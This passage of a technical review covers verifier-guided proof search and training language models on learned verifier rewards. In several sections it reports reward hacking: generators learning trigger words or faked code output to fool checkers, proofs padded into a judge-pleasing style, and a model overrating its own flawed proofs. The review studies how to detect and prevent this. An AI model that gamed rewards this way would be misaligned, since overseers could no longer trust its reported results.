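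*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 64 proofs of each problem and has the model check each one 64 times, without a reference solution. Each check gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In every round, the system takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that found faults. The model writes a revised proof for each proof-check pair. The search stops when one proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

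This takes a lot of computation. Each round produces 512 new proofs, and checking each one 64 times takes 32,768 checks. Sixteen rounds would take more than half a million checks for one problem.

Passing 64 checks is also a weaker guarantee when the search produces so many proofs. If each check has an independent 5% chance of detecting a subtle error, a proof with that error passes all 64 checks 3.8% of the time, so about 19 out of 512 such proofs would pass. All 512 would pass if the model never detected the error.

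Even so, the results were good. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found complete solutions to 20 of 24 problems:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed every check. On the other problems, it usually found real faults in its own proofs.

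Shao, Luo and colleagues do not report contest scores without the search, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. In a separate test on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, proofs improved when the model could revise them up to seven times. But the system's own verifier graded those proofs, and it may miss the same errors as the generator.

### MaxProof

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a smaller search that the Chinese company MiniMax built for its M3 model:

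1. Write 32 proofs and check each one four times. A proof's score is the lowest of its four marks out of 7.
2. Stop if two proofs have full marks.
3. Otherwise, choose up to four of the best imperfect proofs, leaving out near-duplicates.
4. Write two new versions of each. One repairs the listed errors, and the other tries a different route. Both use short summaries of the other attempts.
5. Check the new proofs, add them to the pool and return to step 2, for up to ten rounds.
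6. Hold a knockout tournament among the top four proofs, with three votes per match.

The search needs at most 112 proofs and 448 checks per problem. It waits for two proofs with perfect scores because one could be a false positive. The second proof gives less protection if both descend from the same attempt, since they may share an error.

According to MiniMax's *MaxProof* blog post, one of the most useful changes was to make the verifier separate what a proof states from what the verifier has inferred. This guards against the failure described earlier, in which a verifier fills a gap in a proof with its own argument.

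With a single attempt per problem, M3 scored 27 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 26 out of 42 on USAMO 2026. With MaxProof, it scored 35 and 36. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also give the best score in the pool after each round, which helps to show where the gains came from:

| Total out of 42 | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Best proofs after the search | 35 | 40 |
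| Proofs chosen by the tournament | 35 | 36 |

On USAMO, the first 32 proofs of each problem included enough good ones for the final score of 36, so most of the gain seems to have come from sampling and selection, and little from repair. On IMO, repairs and rewrites added 11 points. One repair filled in a vague induction argument. On another problem, the pool stayed at 6 out of 7 for most of the search, until a rewrite used a different argument. On the hardest IMO problem, every proof scored zero throughout, so the search had nothing useful to repair.

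These figures are not fully consistent. For IMO, the best of 32 proofs scores lower than a single attempt, which should not happen, so the two rows probably come from different runs or graders. According to the paper's notes, one USAMO problem reached full marks only in the fourth round, but the paper's table shows full marks from the start.

The tournament lost all four of its USAMO points on Problem 2. No proof scored above 2 out of 7 until a rewrite in the eighth round earned 6, but the tournament selected a proof worth 2, apparently because the model preferred its style. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that this can happen when the verifier's scores are close together. If that was the case here, the verifier gave similar scores to finalists that were four points apart, and asking the same model to compare them directly did not correct the mistake.

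On Problem 3, the best proof scored 6 throughout because the lowest judge's score was used. One judge gave it full marks, but another marked a step as needing more justification. More rounds of search did not settle the disagreement.

Experts reviewed the chosen proofs and agreed that all those with full marks were complete and correct. It is less clear how well the verifier would do on a new problem, because its published prompt template includes a reference solution, although the published algorithm gives the verifier only the problem and the proof. If the contest runs used reference solutions, the search had help that would not be available for an unsolved problem.

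## Verifier scores as training rewards

Selection and search leave the generator unchanged, but training on verifier scores shifts it toward outputs that score highly. A mistake that the verifier gives a high score can therefore go from appearing once in 1,000 samples to being the generator's usual output.

### From a score to a reward

Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round as follows:

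1. The generator writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. The verifier scores each one.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which shows how the solution did compared with the rest of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters so that solutions with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

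If the verifier accepts two of eight solutions, each accepted solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected solution has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem, but one response in 1,000 contains a trick that the verifier accepts. If each round of training raises the odds of such a response by 10%, these responses will make up half of the total after 73 rounds and 99% after 121. Best-of-n does not change the generator, so the rate would stay at one sample in 1,000. The trick spreads most easily on problems like this one, where the generator produces no correct solutions that could be rewarded instead. The same trick may also earn rewards on many other problems.

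### Errors the generator can learn to trigger

Some verifier errors do little harm. Rad and colleagues studied random errors, which strike correct or incorrect solutions at fixed rates regardless of what they contain. The generator can't learn to cause such errors. The difference between the average advantage of a correct solution and that of an incorrect one is then

J / σ, where J = TPR − (1 − TNR)

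and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, the generator improves. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Zhou and colleagues' verifier had TNRs of 0.68 and 0.17 with a weak and a strong generator. With a TPR of 0.9, J would be 0.58 and 0.07, so the stronger generator would learn far more slowly from the same verifier.

In theory, random errors affect only the speed of learning, but real training runs end before the generator has caught up with one trained on clean rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites programming experiments by Rad and colleagues in which accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances.

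Systematic verifier errors depend on what the solution contains, so a generator can learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on the faulty rewards.

One faulty checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker. With the "Certainly" checker, the generator learned to open with that word and then mostly calculated correctly. With the "python" checker, it learned to write code that it could not run and then made up the output.

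Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an exact checker would have given to all responses containing a given pattern. If the average is positive, responses with the pattern are correct more often than others. Rewarding a common pattern with a positive average stalled progress, while rewarding a common pattern with a negative average made the generator much worse. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to disappear because correct solutions also earned rewards and displaced them.

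A verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained generator would be. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and training stalled once nearly every wrong answer passed. A narrower version accepted only close answers on one side of the right one. It made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse generator, probably because it trained the generator to give answers that were too high or too low.

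Wrongful rejections did less damage than wrongful acceptances. Even when a checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. But if a verifier rejects every solution in some area of mathematics, the generator gets no reward to learn from in that area.

Real verifiers do not always have faults that a generator can exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. They report that the gaps in the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

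### MiniMax's first attempt

Training a model on proofs requires a learned verifier or a lot of human grading. MiniMax used a single judge with a rubric while developing M2, the predecessor of its M3 model. Chen and colleagues report that the training metrics seemed to keep improving, but a closer look showed that the generator was learning to produce whatever the judge scored highly.

MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of all proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 with the independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. MiniMax does not report how many proofs scored at least 0.7 in training, so it is unclear how much the training judge's precision fell.

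The style of the proofs changed much more:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
| Proofs that open with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs that open with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

Headings such as "Step 1" and sections called "Verification" also came to appear in 70–80% of proofs. At difficult points, the generator often wrote phrases like "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument. A long proof is more likely to mention what the rubric requires, which may be why longer proofs scored higher.

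These habits raised the proofs' scores without improving the mathematics, though none of them makes a proof wrong and some would help a human reader. Because the style shifted gradually, the team also concluded that testing a verifier once, before training, is not enough. The team built a dashboard of nine warning signs, including changes in length, repeated openings, vague arguments and a growing gap between training and evaluation scores.

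### The redesign for M3

For M3, the team replaced the single judge with four layers:

1. Simple rules give a score of zero to obviously abnormal outputs, such as extremely long ones.
2. A model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style has less influence on the score.
3. Three verifier set-ups score the proof. They use two different models, and some have a rubric while others must find errors without one.
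4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The team also discarded groups of proofs whose scores were nearly equal. Under GRPO's formula, if half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A tiny difference that may be noise would therefore affect training as much as a large one.

Chen and colleagues argue that a verifier used for training should above all avoid false positives, even if it rejects more correct proofs and its average accuracy does not improve. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, and make their mistakes independently. If all three must accept, an incorrect proof has to fool every judge, so the share of incorrect proofs accepted falls to 0.8%. The share of correct proofs accepted also falls, to 73%, and balanced accuracy, the average of the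 accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs, rises only from 85% to 86%.

Experiments by Egashira and colleagues support this argument. Wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, while false positives that the generator could learn to trigger stalled or ruined it. The case for the panel is weaker if errors are purely random. J is 0.70 for the single judge and 0.72 for the panel, so the generator would learn at a similar rate from either. The panel's strictness can also hinder learning on hard problems. If only one proof in a group of 16 is correct, the panel would reject it 27% of the time, and the generator would then learn nothing useful from that problem.

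MiniMax mainly used the latest frontier models from other developers as judges for M3, because its own models were not yet reliable enough at checking proofs. The verifier was therefore probably stronger than the generator, so M3's success is little evidence of whether a weaker verifier could have trained it. MiniMax also reports no M3 figure to compare with the rise from 2.9% to 8.0%, and no separate tests of the layers, so it is hard to tell which layers mattered.

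MiniMax then used the judges' output to train a verifier of its own:

reward = 0.7·(match with the judges' list of errors) + 0.3·(match with their verdict)

Like Kong and colleagues' critique reward, this reward depends mostly on finding the right errors, so guessing the verdict adds little to it. The new verifier learned from the strict panel's combined verdict, so it would presumably also learn any error the whole panel shared.

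### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier for the verifier

Shao and colleagues instead used DeepSeek's own models to provide the rewards. They collected 17,503 proof problems from a mathematics contest website, had a model write proofs, and paid experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0.

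The verifier lists the faults it finds and then predicts the expert's score. Its first reward was

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where the format term is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if not. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier earns full marks for predicting 0 even if it makes up the fault.

To close the loophole, the team had experts grade the verifier's critiques and trained a second verifier on these grades. Shao and colleagues call it a meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, which is easier than finding faults from scratch. Its rating became a third term:

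reward = format × score accuracy × critique quality

With this reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier rated the critiques, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could be the same kind of drift that MiniMax saw, although the test proofs were not in the training data.

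The generator also has to assess itself. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and then check it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an honest critique:

reward = format × (0.76·proof score + 0.24·self-assessment)

The self-assessment term is high if the generator predicts the verifier's score and describes the faults accurately. The table assumes that a critique with the right score gets full marks for quality and one with the wrong score gets none.

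| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. It can't increase its reward by writing bad proofs and admitting their faults, because an honest critique of a better proof earns the same 0.24 on top of the proof's own score. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before finishing. But a critique counts as honest only if it agrees with the verifier, so the generator loses reward for admitting an error that the verifier missed.

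### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and expert grading became slower. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by spending more computation on each proof:

1. The verifier checks the proof many times.
2. Whenever a check reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that report several times and confirms it by majority vote.
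3. If enough of the checks with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no check reports a genuine fault, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Checking a solution many times can catch an error that a single check would usually miss. Training the verifier on the resulting label can then teach it to find such errors in fewer checks, which better prepares it for the next generator. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

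The method depends on the verifier sometimes detecting each kind of error. If it never detects one kind, every affected proof gets a score of 1, and training teaches the verifier to accept such errors with more confidence. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but don't give an agreement rate.

Each round trained the verifier first and then used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and verify proofs, so neither was clearly stronger at the start of a round. The verifier's main advantage was that it could check each proof many times when producing labels.

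Human experts graded the proofs from the contests described earlier and from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half of that set, the model did better than the Gemini Deep Think system that reached gold-medal level at the IMO. These results are good evidence that the system can produce correct proofs, since a generator that had only learned to get flawed proofs past its verifier would not have achieved them.

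The experts saw only proofs chosen by search. The results without search come from the system's own verifier, which scored DeepSeek's generator above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. That comparison may favour DeepSeek's model, because the other two were not trained to score well with this verifier.

### Learned rewards and answer matching

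An answer matcher can also supply rewards, although it rejects some right answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. J is 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the model.

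In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned verifier can make up for a matcher's tendency to reject correct answers. Common matchers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when the generator was stronger, because stronger generators solve problems with more complicated answers. The learned verifiers all saw the reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two answers were equivalent, which is much easier than judging a solution without a reference.

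A matcher scored Qwen2.5-7B's responses during training, and in some runs a second verifier checked the responses that the matcher rejected. Most of these second verifiers were much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of reward | Best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 55.0% |
| Matcher, then an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% |
| Matcher, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 55.6% |

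Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate on a fixed test set but less useful for training the generator. On the responses that the matcher had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its true positive rate from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses did not, and the generator's accuracy later collapsed. Some verifiers accept empty or trivial responses as correct.

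The untrained model had similar weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it with deliberately misleading responses, but the generator did not exploit them during training. The researchers suggest that the generator was too weak to discover them. If so, a reward that is safe for one generator may fail with a stronger one.

A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning did better, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues think this is partly because it writes no reasoning that a misleading response could steer. Written reasoning improved accuracy in most of the earlier comparisons, but those verifiers had to find errors without a reference answer. Comparing an answer with a reference takes less reasoning, so omitting the reasoning reduces accuracy less.

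*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares a smaller and a larger judge on programming problems. Qwen3 8B wrote the code, and the judges had to predict which tests it would pass without running the tests.

| Source of reward | Best share of tests passed on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 70.4% |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 87.1% |
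| Running the tests | 90.0% |

The scores include a small penalty for badly formatted answers. Training with the smaller judge improved the generator at first, but the generator's true performance soon peaked and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so the smaller judge's main weakness was accepting too many wrong ones. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in more than size.

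How much a learned reward helps depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier helped most when answers were hard to compare using rules, and made little difference when most answers were numbers.

Answer matching is also a flawed reward, because it credits right answers reached by bad reasoning. Rao and colleagues found that accepted solutions were more often wrong when it took many attempts to get them. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two gave three times as many pairs, but slightly lower average accuracy on five benchmarks (20.7% compared with 21.7%).

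### Training generator and verifier together

One way to keep a verifier up to date is to train it alongside the generator.

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates three training steps for the generator with one for the verifier. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the verifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model at mathematics. The verifier judges each step of a solution and then the whole, and earns its reward when the overall verdict agrees with an answer matcher. The generator's reward combines the matcher's result with the verifier's judgement of each step:

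advantage = (1 − α)·(advantage from the final answer) + α·(advantage from the steps)

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, so the learned verifier guides early training and then has almost no influence. This limits how much the generator can gain by exploiting the verifier's errors.

After 200 generator steps, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training with the matcher alone. Accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled from 10% to 20%, or three more problems out of 30. The result suggests that a verifier can help a generator that starts as the better solver, at least when an answer matcher guides the training of both.

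Early in the joint training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything and the training nearly failed. *RL Tango* fixed this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was less common.

In a smaller experiment, two 1.5-billion-parameter models worked on a puzzle of joining the last letters of words. When the verifier stayed fixed, the generator ended up worse than with no verifier. However, the fixed verifier was inaccurate from the beginning, so this doesn't show that a good verifier would fail if it stayed fixed.

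Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Tests provided the labels. For each program in a pair, the model gives a score v between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if not:

reward for the program = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

The cut-off at 0.2 prevents a failure that the team calls the "safe bet". Without it, a score of 0.5 earns half the maximum reward for any program, and the model learned to score everything near 0.5.

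A second failure could occur when the model also compared pairs of wrong programs. It could start writing empty programs, because these were easy to recognise as wrong and so earned the verifier's reward. The team stopped this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. The problem arose because the same model earned both the generator's and the verifier's rewards. A separate generator would gain nothing by making the verifier's job easier.

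Joint training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.7 to 8.7 points on three programming benchmarks, compared with training only to write programs. It also worked better than training the verifier on programs the original model wrote in advance, which supports keeping the verifier's training data current.

All of these systems rely on an outside source of truth, such as tests or reference answers. *Sci-CoE* (2026) uses a few labels in a first stage, then trains a solver and a verifier together without labels. The two could come to agree on wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a related failure in a system that rewarded whatever answer most of the generator's samples gave. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the rewards kept rising.

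A modest number of reliable labels can prevent this. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Egashira and colleagues similarly switched to the exact checker for some training steps. Using it for every tenth step was mostly enough when the faulty checker had only stalled progress, but they had to use it for every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the generator usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers.

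Retraining a verifier on text that has fooled it also helps, but only for a time. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge this way cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse in the test. A new search then found other text that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen results on older benchmarks can also mislead. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, possibly because the model had seen the problems before. It could often complete them from the first 60% of the text. A study that uses such benchmarks therefore needs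 to compare its verifier with random rewards as well as an untrained model.
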